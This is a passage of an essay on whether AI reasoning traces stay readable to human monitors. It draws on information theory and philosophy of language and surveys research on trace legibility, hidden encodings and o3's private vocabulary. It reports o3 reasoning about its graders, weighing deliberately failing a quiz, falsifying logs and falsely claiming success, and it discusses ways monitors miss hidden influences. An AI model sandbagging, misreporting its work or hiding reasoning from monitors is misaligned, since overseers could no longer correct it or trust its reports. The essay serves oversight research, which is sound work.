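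The trace also lists cards in curly brackets. One card is followed by "+2", two cards by "+1", and three cards by "FULL", so the puzzle apparently has three spare spaces. A player can work this out without having seen the model's notation. Other parts of the trace stay obscure, and nobody can check whether the model's plan was any good without the layout of the cards. Card game rules also limit the possible readings unusually tightly. They rule out 96% of the wrong readings of a single arrow, which few other subjects would do.

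A reader with the wrong codebook can do worse than a reader with none. If someone other than the twin receives Shannon's shortened line, they may fill the first dash wrongly, use that mistake to guess the next letter, and end up with a sentence the writer never wrote. A specialist who expects the wrong argument could misread a page of notes in the same way.

The commenter's proposal that a second copy of a model could translate its traces is close to Shannon's twin. However, Shannon's twin writes out English, while a copied model might use a strange trace to reach the right answer without being able to produce a translation that a person could check.

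### Could a language be closed to everyone else?

The calculations so far assume that a reader has some idea of what a message might say. Shannon acknowledged the limits of this assumption, noting that any estimate of the possibilities might be worthless for intercepted messages between Martian invaders. Philosophers have gone further and asked whether a language could be impossible for anyone but its speaker to understand.

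Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations*, from section 243 onwards, that there could not be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that he did not mean secret diaries or personal codes, since other people could in principle decipher those.

Wittgenstein's main example is a diary. Someone has a sensation, concentrates on it and writes "S", intending to write "S" again whenever the sensation returns. They can't define the sign for anyone else or link it to behaviour that others could observe. Some days later they write "S" again. If "S" now means whatever they are feeling at that moment, they can't be wrong, and he held that a use of a sign can't be right unless it could have been wrong.

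Someone who uses "S" for a private sensation might say it means the sensation they named the first time, but their only evidence that they gave the sign a meaning then is that they seem to remember doing so. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its story is true. He concludes that such a language would be unintelligible even to its supposed speaker. If a gauge showed that the person's blood pressure rose whenever they wrote "S", the sign would have a use, but other people could then learn it too.

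According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the diarist has not shown that there was any definition to remember, so the problem arises before memory is involved. Many early critics instead took the argument to be about unreliable memory, and objected that memory is just as unreliable for public words.

The main remaining dispute is whether a language needs an actual community or only the possibility that others could learn it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke took the first view in 1982. Any finite list of sums a person has done fits both ordinary addition and countless odd rules that would give different answers to sums not yet tried. Kripke argued that no fact about the person settles which rule they meant by "plus". On his reading of Wittgenstein, people can say that someone means addition only because that person's answers agree with the community's.

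Opponents point to a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth and invents signs for the things around him. He can be mistaken about trees and goats because they exist whatever he thinks of them, and a visitor could in principle learn his signs. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* further objects that saying Crusoe can be right or wrong because others could correct him assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If he has a language, it is surely because of facts about him and his world, whether or not a visitor could ever arrive.

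The outcome has limited bearing on private notes. If "kettle" stands for a stored result, an outsider can test a guess about its meaning against the writer's later calculations, which use that result. Belshaw compares the card-puzzle trace with Wittgenstein's private language and leans towards calling the trace compression, partly because the model returns to ordinary language when it reports its findings. Even if Wittgenstein was right, his argument excludes only a language that nobody else could ever learn, so a particular notebook or trace may still be hard to read.

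In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", the American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what an interpreter would need in order to understand a speaker of an unknown language. He began with the sentences the speaker accepts as true and the circumstances in which they accept them. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains nearby, that sentence may mean "it is raining". But this works only if the speaker usually notices the rain, so an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Davidson's solution, known as the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. He accepted that more than one interpretation might still fit the evidence.

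Charitable interpretation can lead a monitor to miss a model's mistakes. If a step in a trace looks wrong, a charitable reader may decide that one of the words has an unusual sense that makes the step valid. The more freely a reader allows for private meanings, the more mistakes they can explain away. Davidson's interpreter can look outside to see whether it is raining, and a monitor needs similar evidence from outside the trace, such as the task or the files that the model changed.

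### The cost of a solution that exists

A text can have only one sensible reading and still take impractically long to decode. Shannon imagined a machine that tried one million keys per second on a simple substitution cipher. It would take about 3 trillion years to find the right key, even though about 28 letters are enough to give the message a unique solution.

People can solve substitution ciphers quickly because they work out the key letter by letter instead of trying whole keys. They guess that the most common letter stands for E, check whether the guess makes sense, and move on to the next letter. In a message of 200 letters, counting letter frequencies alone reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of about a trillion. If each test could rule out half the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough to find the right one.

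The number of tests needed therefore depends heavily on whether a reader can check one guess at a time. In the example of 20 terms with new senses, testing each term separately would take at most 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 tests. If the terms came in pairs that made sense only together, the reader would need up to a billion tests. If no guess could be checked until all 20 were in place, the reader would have 10⁸⁰ combinations to try. Private notes are probably closer to the first case when the writer keeps using ordinary words around the new terms, and they become harder to decode as the writer defines new terms using older private ones.

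Extra text also makes decoding easier. Shannon explained that a codebreaker with only the minimum text may have a unique solution but need a great deal of work to find it, and that the work falls quickly as the amount of text grows, until more text no longer helps. The unicity distance is therefore a poor target for anyone who has to do the decoding.

Shannon noted that a cipher is good enough if the information it hides is out of date by the time someone solves it. Ramanujan's theorems were still true after Berndt had spent twenty years working on them, but a monitor meant to block a harmful action has to understand the trace before the model acts.

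## Is a reasoning trace more like inner speech, a notebook or neither?

A reasoning trace is closest to the rough working people do on scrap paper. A model writes it down and rereads it, as people do with a notebook. But the trace has no intended reader, which makes it more like inner speech. It differs from both because training rewards whatever text came before a right answer.

| | Inner speech | Private notebook | Reasoning trace |
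|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | One person | One person, often over years | A model, usually within minutes |
| Who reads it | Only the speaker | The writer, and sometimes strangers much later | The model as it writes, and sometimes a monitor |
| What remains | Only what the speaker remembers | The pages | The full text while the model works, and longer if the developer stores it |
| What shapes the style | What the speaker already knows, and how hard the task is | Learned notation, habit and what the writer expects to remember | Human writing, then rewards |
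| Does the text do any of the work? | Sometimes, though people also think without words | It holds results the writer can't keep in mind | On hard enough problems, it has to |

### A writer with no memory beyond the page

People who make notes remember some of what they leave out. The engineer who wrote "cf Tues" may remember what happened on Tuesday. A model has no such memories. It computes each new token from the question, the text so far and its weights (the numbers fixed by training).

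Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this point against DeepSeek, whose report on its R1 models highlighted an "aha moment" in a trace. When a person says "aha", something has just changed in their mind. They argue that when a model writes "aha", the only change is that it has one more token to read. That is a little too strong, because a transformer also reuses results it computed for earlier tokens, though anyone with the weights and the same text could recompute them.

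This should make a trace easier to recover than a notebook, since none of the evidence is in a dead person's memory. But the weights also contain whatever ways of using words the model picked up in training, and nobody can look those up as John Smith could have looked up Pepys's shorthand.

*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that a reasoning trace is ordinary text that the model has learned to put in a separate channel. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose weights anyone can download, writes one marker before its "analysis" channel and another before its "final" channel, and software uses these markers to separate the two. Developers of closed models usually hide the analysis and show users a summary at most. Ronacher, a software developer, is partly guessing about closed models, but also reports that when users turned reasoning off, some older models typed their working into a command line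 and sent it to a destination that discards everything it receives.

Human readers can still influence the style indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if people see traces while they rate a model's answers, their opinion of the traces may affect the ratings, and later training may pass those preferences on to the model.

### Why the text starts out human

In Vygotsky's account, children learn language with other people before they use it to direct themselves. Models go through a similar sequence. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing, then reward it for right answers. A model that took "kettle" to mean a stored result would do badly at predicting what people write after "she filled the kettle". A model does better if it uses the word roughly as people do, and it brings that usage into its first reasoning traces.

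*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives two conditions for expecting an intermediate text to keep its human meaning. First, training directly pushed the text to imitate human writing or to look good to people. Second, training contained only weak incentives to do anything else. An incentive that pushes against ordinary language is worse than one that is unrelated to it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since adopted these conditions.

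Outcome-based reinforcement learning weakens the second condition. The model has still learned from human text, but training now also favors traces that help it get answers right. This reward depends little on the language of the trace, whereas a penalty on length directly discourages ordinary prose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged in March 2026 that for current models the new pressure was much weaker than the original training on human text, so traces probably remained interpretable. They warned that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change this.

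Redwood's version of the second condition is much more lenient. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call a text "natural-language-rooted" if the model began by imitating human material, still writes with the same tokens, and has not been altered to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning never disqualifies a trace, even if it includes harsh length penalties or the result is illegible. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model and that would separate today's models from designs that reason in long lists of numbers. The rule does this, but a trace full of words with private meanings would also pass.

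Even when both of DeepMind's conditions hold, they only give us reason to expect that people can understand what a text states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that repeatedly revises a whole draft. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader understands both but can't tell what caused the change, so the reader reaches the second level of recovery but not the third. Ordinary traces usually do better, because the model learned from written human reasoning as well as from human words.

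### The case against calling it thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop calling traces thoughts or reasoning, mainly because the text often doesn't lead to the answer by any logic a reader could check, whether or not it sounds human. Their clearest evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search of that maze by a standard method called A\*, and a correct path. A\* repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest total of steps so far plus estimated distance to the goal. The record lists each cell when the search finds it and again when the search has dealt with it. For a second group of models, the researchers shuffled the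 records so that each maze came with the search of a different maze.

They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how each model did on new mazes of the type it had trained on. A trace counts as valid only if it is a faultless A\* search of the right maze and produces the path the model gave.

| Maze type and training records | Mazes solved | Valid traces among those | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among those |
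|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct records | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, shuffled records | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct records | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, shuffled records | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes without loops, so writing a trace helped greatly. But a trace from the wrong maze helped at least as much as one from the right maze. When the researchers mixed correct and shuffled traces, performance fell at intermediate mixtures and recovered as nearly all the traces became irrelevant. They suggest that the models benefited from a consistent pattern, regardless of its meaning.

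A single bad step makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid. This strict standard may account for some of the invalid traces from models trained on correct records, but not for the success of models trained on shuffled ones. A bigger limitation is that these models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and had never learned a human language, so the main reason to expect readable traces did not apply to them. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe question-answering experiments in which language models trained on incorrect traces did better than those trained on correct ones.

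In all these cases, researchers supplied the irrelevant traces and trained models to copy them. The results show that a trace can improve answers without explaining them, but not that this is common when models develop their own traces. The model whose validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4% is closer to that situation, because it started from correct records and the errors increased during reinforcement learning.

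Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating a long trace as a sign of hard thinking. Human inner speech may expand when a task is difficult, but the maze models' traces didn't do so reliably. On mazes like those in its training, one model's trace lengths ranked the problems by difficulty almost exactly as A\* did (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). On another type of maze the correlation was 0.02, although the model couldn't solve any of those. Even when the start and goal lay in open space with no walls, a model often wrote until it reached its length limit.

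They also report an experiment in which people who saw traces or summaries of them became more likely to accept wrong answers. As an alternative, they tentatively propose thinking of a trace as an addition to the question that makes a right answer more likely:

P(correct | question + added text) > P(correct | question)

This inequality can hold even if no person understands the added text. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces may contain readable reasoning, but they consider this accidental and think it may fade as outcome-based training increases. DeepMind's researchers see the same risk, and the two groups differ mainly over how much to rely on traces now.

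### The reply from hard problems

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that tends to write out its reasoning and one that has to. A tendency can disappear with the next round of training. The necessity comes from the transformer's design, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues put numbers on it. They estimated the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the chain is no longer than:

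4,370 + 8 × log₂(number of tokens the model reads)

At the model's maximum of about 32,768 tokens, the limit is 4,370 + 8 × 15 = 4,490 operations in sequence. Doubling the text to read adds only eight more. Writing a token, however, lets the model start another chain from where the last one ended, so a calculation that needed a million operations in sequence would take at least 223 written tokens. Larger models can do more between tokens, but Redwood Research found no open model of this kind with a limit above 17,000.

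So on a hard enough problem, the model must pass some information through the trace. Whether a person can understand that information depends largely on the model's training in human text, which the small maze models lacked. Those models also wrote out the path move by move, which gave them more steps of computation even when the trace before it was irrelevant.

The limit could also rise if developers change the design. In September 2026 Redwood Research noted that monitors have substantially more trouble with the traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than with those of earlier OpenAI models. It called the cause unclear but thought longer hidden chains might have contributed. Sheffield and colleagues later quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, longer chains can explain at most part of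 the change.

A model may also need its trace to reach an answer but omit from the trace something that influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model might need the trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account while computing a single token, so a monitor reading the trace would not learn that age mattered.

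They tested this on problems where the models had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a trace. For each detail in a patient's record, they compared how often the model was right with and without it. If a model were right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without, then at least a fifth of its right answers must have depended on it:

(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

On one difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical detail at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the traces. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to be reliable only when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is meant to detect. An elaborate plan to sabotage a project might require that many steps, but a simple bias probably would not.

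### Does the exact wording carry hidden information?

A trace might also contain readable reasoning and a hidden message at the same time. For example, a model could use a numbered list to record one result and a bulleted list to record another, then refer back to the type of list later. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for this in 2025, in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*

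The obvious way to test whether a model's trace carries hidden information is to reword the trace while the model is still writing it and see whether the model does worse. Unfamiliar text can also distract a model, however, even when its trace contains nothing hidden. In an early trial, merely asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%.

Roger therefore had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached correct answers to maths problems. The paraphraser followed rules that standardized the style, and its wording varied at random, so that any code based on wording would be hard to preserve. In one example, "Actually, let me just think about plotting these three points" became "Let's plot these three points". Roger then trained one copy of the base model (the network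 before it had learned to reason in this way) on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.

The two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 attempts at problems from a standard maths test. If the original wording had contained information the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done clearly worse. Smaller base models scored much lower, but the choice of traces again made little difference. A second method, which paraphrased each trace in pieces and produced a less consistent style, gave worse results, especially with small models.

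Roger also trained models to leave the trace empty or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, even though counting gave the model thousands of extra tokens to compute with, so on these problems the benefit of a trace came from its content. In the maze experiments, by contrast, irrelevant traces worked well, but those traces were searches of the wrong maze, which are much less monotonous than counting. Removing 20% of the words at random also hurt performance a lot, but Roger considered that result ambiguous because a model may simply struggle to learn from text with missing words.

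The experiment has several limits. The paraphraser may have left some hidden patterns intact. A code could also have helped the original model discover good methods, which the new model learned from the paraphrases without needing the code. The test covered only maths problems and an early version of one model, whose traces were already in plain English.

Compressed traces would be a harder case for the paraphrase test. If "kettle" had a private meaning, a paraphraser that replaced it with "pot for boiling water" would destroy that meaning, and the new model's accuracy should fall. But if the paraphraser took "kettle" for a technical term and copied it unchanged, the private meaning could survive and the test would fail to detect it.

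## Do models borrow human shorthand or develop usage of their own?

It matters where a model's odd wording comes from, because anyone can paraphrase wording that has an ordinary equivalent. Language models learn from many hurried notes, forum posts and worked solutions, so a clipped trace may copy how people write in a rush. Training may also give a model habits that no person ever had. The best evidence of copying comes from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, and the best evidence of new habits from OpenAI's o3.

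### Abbreviations that save nothing

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange reasoning traces. The first, and the one that worries people most, is that a model develops a new language because it solves problems better that way. The following year, 1a3orn looked for signs of such a language in DeepSeek V3.2.

The model had to work out the order of several events, each named after an animal, from a set of constraints. Anyone can generate new puzzles of this kind, so the model had almost certainly not seen them before. Early in a trace, it wrote mostly grammatical sentences, occasionally omitting a verb. Later in the same trace, it dropped more verbs, left out spaces and wrote in clipped, informal phrases. Simple counts also show that forms of the verb "to be" became rarer as a trace went on, and that more of the punctuation had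 no space after it, as in "1,2,3,4".

DeepSeek gave long traces slightly less reward during training, so one might suppose that the model invented this shorthand to save tokens. In that case the shorthand should take fewer tokens than ordinary words. But here is what some of its abbreviations cost:

| Full name | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
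| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

A longer passage that used the abbreviations took 92 tokens. With the full words restored and everything else unchanged, it took 89.

Writing "Dg" for "dog" saves a person a letter, but it can't save a model any tokens. Most common words, including "dog", are single tokens in a model's vocabulary, and no abbreviation can use fewer than one. An unusual string such as "Dg" may need two. The model seems to have learned the habit from human notes.

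*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) divides the tokens in reasoning traces into two types. Some belong to predictable, recurring phrases that hold the reasoning together, and others carry less predictable content specific to the problem. Zhao and colleagues use this difference to build "supertokens" that shorten the trace. Shannon's reasoning also implies that a writer can save the most by shortening predictable phrases. DeepSeek's model instead abbreviated the animals' names, which are part of the problem.

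The model also switches to Chinese now and then, although its developers rewarded it for keeping to one language. Most of the Chinese words make sense in context, such as the one for "at least". Occasionally a trace contains a wrong character that sounds like the right one. In one example, the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 (roughly, "don't know either"). The last characters of both phrases are pronounced *dào*. People typing Chinese on an ordinary keyboard spell out the sound and then choose a character, so they can easily choose the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the mistake from people who do.

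Both findings are evidence against models having invented a language to save tokens, but they can't rule out other changes. A familiar word takes the same number of tokens whatever it means. If "dog" had come to stand for an entire line of argument, the token count would be the same, so this test cannot detect semantic drift.

The comparison of 92 tokens with 89 also restored only the shortened words, not the missing verbs, and each missing "is" probably saves a token. The length penalty may have encouraged the clipped style in general, even if it didn't produce the abbreviations. The typing error shows that a phrase came from human text, but not that the model was imitating private notes, since any carelessly typed web page could have supplied the phrase.

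All the counts come from one finished model working on one kind of puzzle. Finding out whether training made the shorthand more common would require comparing earlier and later versions of the model. The writer also read hundreds of traces from other models with published weights and found human shorthand in those too, but this was an overall impression rather than a count.

Human inner speech is thought to expand when a task becomes difficult, whereas these traces became more clipped as they went on. The two patterns are not quite comparable, because the later part of a long trace is not necessarily the hardest. By then the model has set out the names and constraints and may be checking one arrangement after another. The traces look more like the tangram games, in which directors shortened descriptions that their partners had already accepted. A better comparison with inner speech would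 use easy and hard steps from the same point in the trace.

The DeepSeek analysis also argues more generally that people working on hard problems often invent notation, as they did for calculus, but add it to a language they already have. Nobody seems to invent a whole language to solve a problem. Lojban, an artificial language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. Commenters replied that people nearly always use language to communicate with someone, a constraint that reasoning traces lack. They also pointed out that a model never has to design a language, because training gradually adjusts its use of every word as a side effect of whatever else it is learning.

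### Words that changed during o3's training

Human notes are a less convincing source for o3's vocabulary. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared the words in o3's traces with those in web text from 2017. 1a3orn reproduces some of their figures. On science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary text does, and on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, 6,943 times as often. It used "overshadow" at up to 60,000 times the normal rate.

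Ratios like these can mislead when a word is rare in ordinary text. If ordinary text used "marinade" once in ten million words, o3 would still use it only about once in 1,200 words. Subject matter can also raise the ratio, as it would in a cookery book, but o3 was answering questions about science. 1a3orn also treats the two figures for "marinade" as evidence against the idea that o3 uses odd words to hide its plans. If it did, it should use them more when someone is likely to be checking on it, but it used "marinade" slightly less in that case.

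The OpenAI and Apollo researchers also looked at versions of the model saved during capabilities training, the stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. The model almost never used the unusual terms at first, but used them much more often as training went on. Comparing early and late versions of the same model is close to the test needed to evaluate the argument for divergence. However, the researchers measured what the model wrote, not whether readers had more trouble understanding it.

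In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up about what it calls metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, outside the story that the task sets up. For example, a model playing the operator of a water treatment plant might reason about what score it will get for falsifying a log. During capabilities training, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which o3 explicitly remarked that the test looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Metagaming in general also increased on ordinary capability tests. Longer traces don't explain the increase, because in the log scenario metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

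Some of the words that o3 used for graders and monitors were hard to spot. Early in training it rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the story. In a game, for instance, "scoreboard" could mean the display that the players see or the program that grades the model. OpenAI found these terms only through extensive manual review, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" had stood out in the statistics. The terms are also hard for a monitor to detect, because a word like "scoreboard" looks ordinary.

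OpenAI describes this as a change in what the terms mean, but part of it could be a change of subject, with the words keeping their usual meanings. "Watchers" is a natural English word for people who watch, and o3 may have used it more because it wrote more about being watched. One commenter thought any reader could work out what it meant. "Aggregator" is further from ordinary usage, at least as a name for whatever collects a model's scores.

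"Redwood" is a clearer case. OpenAI found that o3 seemed to use the name for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation, much as some people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, though o3 also sometimes guessed that Redwood Research had designed the test. In the five scenarios that OpenAI studied most closely, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", and its highest rate in any scenario was 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens. The evaluation organization METR noticed the same habit in GPT-5, a later model.

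In the published traces, the meaning of "vantage" changes with context. One o3 trace raises the concern that overseers can inspect the "vantage of conversation", which probably means their view of it. In another, "But bigger vantage" introduces a broader consideration, so the word seems to mean something like "point". A third uses the word as a verb, "they vantage", in a run of phrases with no clear meaning. These readings are guesses based on the surrounding text.

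A longer passage, quoted in the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, is difficult to read in several ways. In this scenario, o3 has read that a high score will stop its developers from releasing it, and it considers failing on purpose. It writes that the test can't distinguish "cunning vs incompetent". A reader who knows the scenario can fairly easily work out that this means a clever model that fails deliberately will look the same as one that doesn't know the answers. Soon afterwards, o3 writes "But overshadow parted illusions:", which seems to add nothing, and then makes a sensible remark that ChatGPT normally scores well.

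So a patient reader can recover much of what this trace states, but the reasoning behind o3's decision is harder to work out. The researcher who posted the passage warns that o3's traces jump about so much and depend so heavily on the model's own vocabulary that they fit many conflicting explanations of why it did something. The engineer's note about the hot pump had the same problem because the engineer had left things out, whereas o3 often writes down too many possible reasons.

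### How much of it is filler?

Some of o3's odd wording may carry no meaning. 1a3orn calls such text a "spandrel", a biologists' term for a by-product of evolution that serves no purpose of its own. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning, outcome-based reinforcement learning reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. Such training is more prone to this error than an athlete who wins a big match in red socks and may then wear them to every important match.

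Another possibility is that nonsense helps the model stop repeating itself. In one published trace, o3 repeats the same few words more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then resumes the task. A few hundred tokens of nonsense could separate the model from the line of thought it was stuck on. If so, the strange words should come in large blocks, and deleting them should make the answers somewhat worse. Deleting them should make little or no difference if they are a spandrel (a by-product with no function), and should make the answers much worse if they are a useful private language.

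In one informal test, a user gave o3 a string of words it often uses, beginning "marinade parted illusions", and told it to think until it had worked out what they meant. o3 treated the string as a puzzle. It counted the letters, tried shifting them along the alphabet and listed synonyms such as "soak" and "split". Partway through, it began to produce the same kind of text, writing one 14-word string 14 times in a row, then returned to the puzzle without mentioning the resemblance.

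Another user scattered o3's odd words through a request for a sudoku, and o3 ignored them and answered the request. When the user replaced them with other random words, o3 commented on the nonsense, and the new words visibly affected its answer. This suggests that o3 has learned to treat its own odd words as carrying very little meaning. But a model may handle the same word differently in a user's request and in its own trace, so neither test proves that the words have no effect in o3's trace.

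Asking a model for a definition doesn't settle the question either. One user's model replied that "marinade" was its shorthand for a requirement it had to keep. Another user asked a similar question several times and got unrelated answers, including "let this soak in". Either the word has no fixed meaning or the model can't report what it means.

More controlled work shows that nonsense can survive training in other models too. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes further training on mathematics for small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers varied several settings, including temperature, which controls how often a model picks an unlikely token. Several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, produced accurate answers but left nonsensical tokens in the reasoning traces. A commenter on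 1a3orn's typology quotes a similar report from the developers of CWM, a coding model from Meta. They say that gibberish usually lowers a model's reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later if a few gibberish attempts happen to succeed.

These results support the idea that rewards for correct answers can preserve useless text, but they say little about semantic drift.

### Is o3 typical?

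Readers of the DeepSeek analysis argued at length about how far it applied to other models. One commenter had seen o3's traces from before its safety training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave, and likened them to "my shorthand", in particular to notes typed on a phone. They claimed that words will change meaning under outcome-based training unless developers act to prevent it, though they did not expect models to invent an alien language or fill their traces with loops. On this view, very readable traces should make people suspect that developers put pressure on the text.

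The other side replied that o3 is an outlier. The traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families stay much closer to ordinary English, and some of those models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If rewarding answers naturally produced o3's style, another developer who followed a simple recipe and didn't care much about readability would probably have arrived at it too. On this view, the dialect of OpenAI's models is an accident of how the company trained them, and a different starting point could have produced a more readable style.

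The DeepSeek analysis accepted that a model might give a word like "watchers" a slightly more formal sense, but argued that this fell far short of a new language. The first commenter replied that nobody was predicting a new language, and that the changes in o3's terms went well beyond slightly more formal senses. Even a small private vocabulary could matter for monitoring, because the only changed word in an otherwise ordinary English trace could be the one that refers to the grader.

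The writer who analysed DeepSeek had suspected that OpenAI published only the strangest one in a thousand of o3's traces, but withdrew this after seeing how common the odd words were. The published examples might still come from unusual tasks. The first commenter could answer the claim that only o3 was strange by pointing to GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Many of these foreign words fitted the meaning of the surrounding English sentence, though they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

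Evidence from outside OpenAI is more limited. Arun Jose's study of 14 models found illegible traces in other families, but participants disagreed about whether faulty hosting caused some of them. Anthropic published the card-puzzle trace from Mythos 5, which is dense, but gave no figure for how common such text is.

The sharpest exchange was about what could prove the default view wrong. A critic complained that the view's defender took strange traces as evidence of drift, but explained readable ones by saying that the company must have intervened. The defender replied that if nobody knows how a company trained its model, the model's readable traces are not evidence either way. The defender also accused the other side of the same fault, because it attributed each strange model to a mistake in that model's own training or set-up.

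Both complaints are fair. Strong models with readable traces show that good performance doesn't require o3's style. But few developers say whether they shaped the text of those traces, so these models can't show what happens when developers don't shape it. The o3 results show that usage can shift during real training, but they come from one company's models.

### What developers did to the text

o3's safety training included training on example traces, and it changed how the model wrote. OpenAI released a few traces from before this stage. They contain "Redwood" and other new terms, but far fewer of the repeated strings, such as "disclaim disclaim", for which o3 is best known. The researcher who reported this had assumed that the loops came from capabilities training and was surprised. If a handful of traces is a fair sample, then training on the text itself made o3 harder to read, so it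 would be wrong to assume that such training always leads to tidy English.

Safety training also changed what o3 wrote about. OpenAI compared the share of traces that contained metagaming at the end of the capabilities training it studied and in the released model:

| Scenario | Before safety training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task, which tests whether the model falsely claims success | 62.1% | 58.3% |
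| A quiz in which a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| A log that the model may be tempted to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log scenario, the rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about its graders or only stopped writing about them. Someone with only the released version of o3 could not work out how capabilities training had changed its traces.

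Models also learn from one another. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a later model may inherit an earlier one's habits. This could explain why "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" reappear in GPT-5's traces. If GPT-5 learned them from o3, the two models provide only one piece of evidence for drift. Readable styles can spread in the same way. According to one participant in the dispute, Anthropic says it stopped directly rewarding the style of traces with Claude 4.5 but still began by training those models on traces from earlier models.

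A company can put training pressure on its models' reasoning traces without knowing it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the models grading some of its released models during training could see their reasoning traces. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the traces had become less useful to monitors, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the news.

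The remaining concern comes from the scale of modern training. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood supposes, for the sake of argument, that seeing the trace changed 1% of that grader's scores, and that the entire run covered about ten trillion tokens:

1% × 1.5% × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion tokens

That could be more training pressure than most published experiments on the subject have applied. Both the size of the run and the 1% are guesses, and OpenAI's tests only set an upper limit on how far the grader's scores could have changed.

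Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger share of its training. In about 8% of reinforcement learning attempts for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a technical error exposed the trace to the system that assigned rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that also affected Opus 4.6, in a much smaller number of attempts near the end of training. Nobody knows how such errors affect a model's vocabulary. A grader that can see a trace but has no instructions about it might reward plain English, a confident tone, or nothing in particular.

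A company may influence a model's reasoning traces even if it never shows them to a grader. Redwood Research points out that rewarding well-written answers can change how the model writes its traces. Redwood thinks it very plausible that this spillover and the reuse of older outputs affect traces more than the small amount of accidental grading does.

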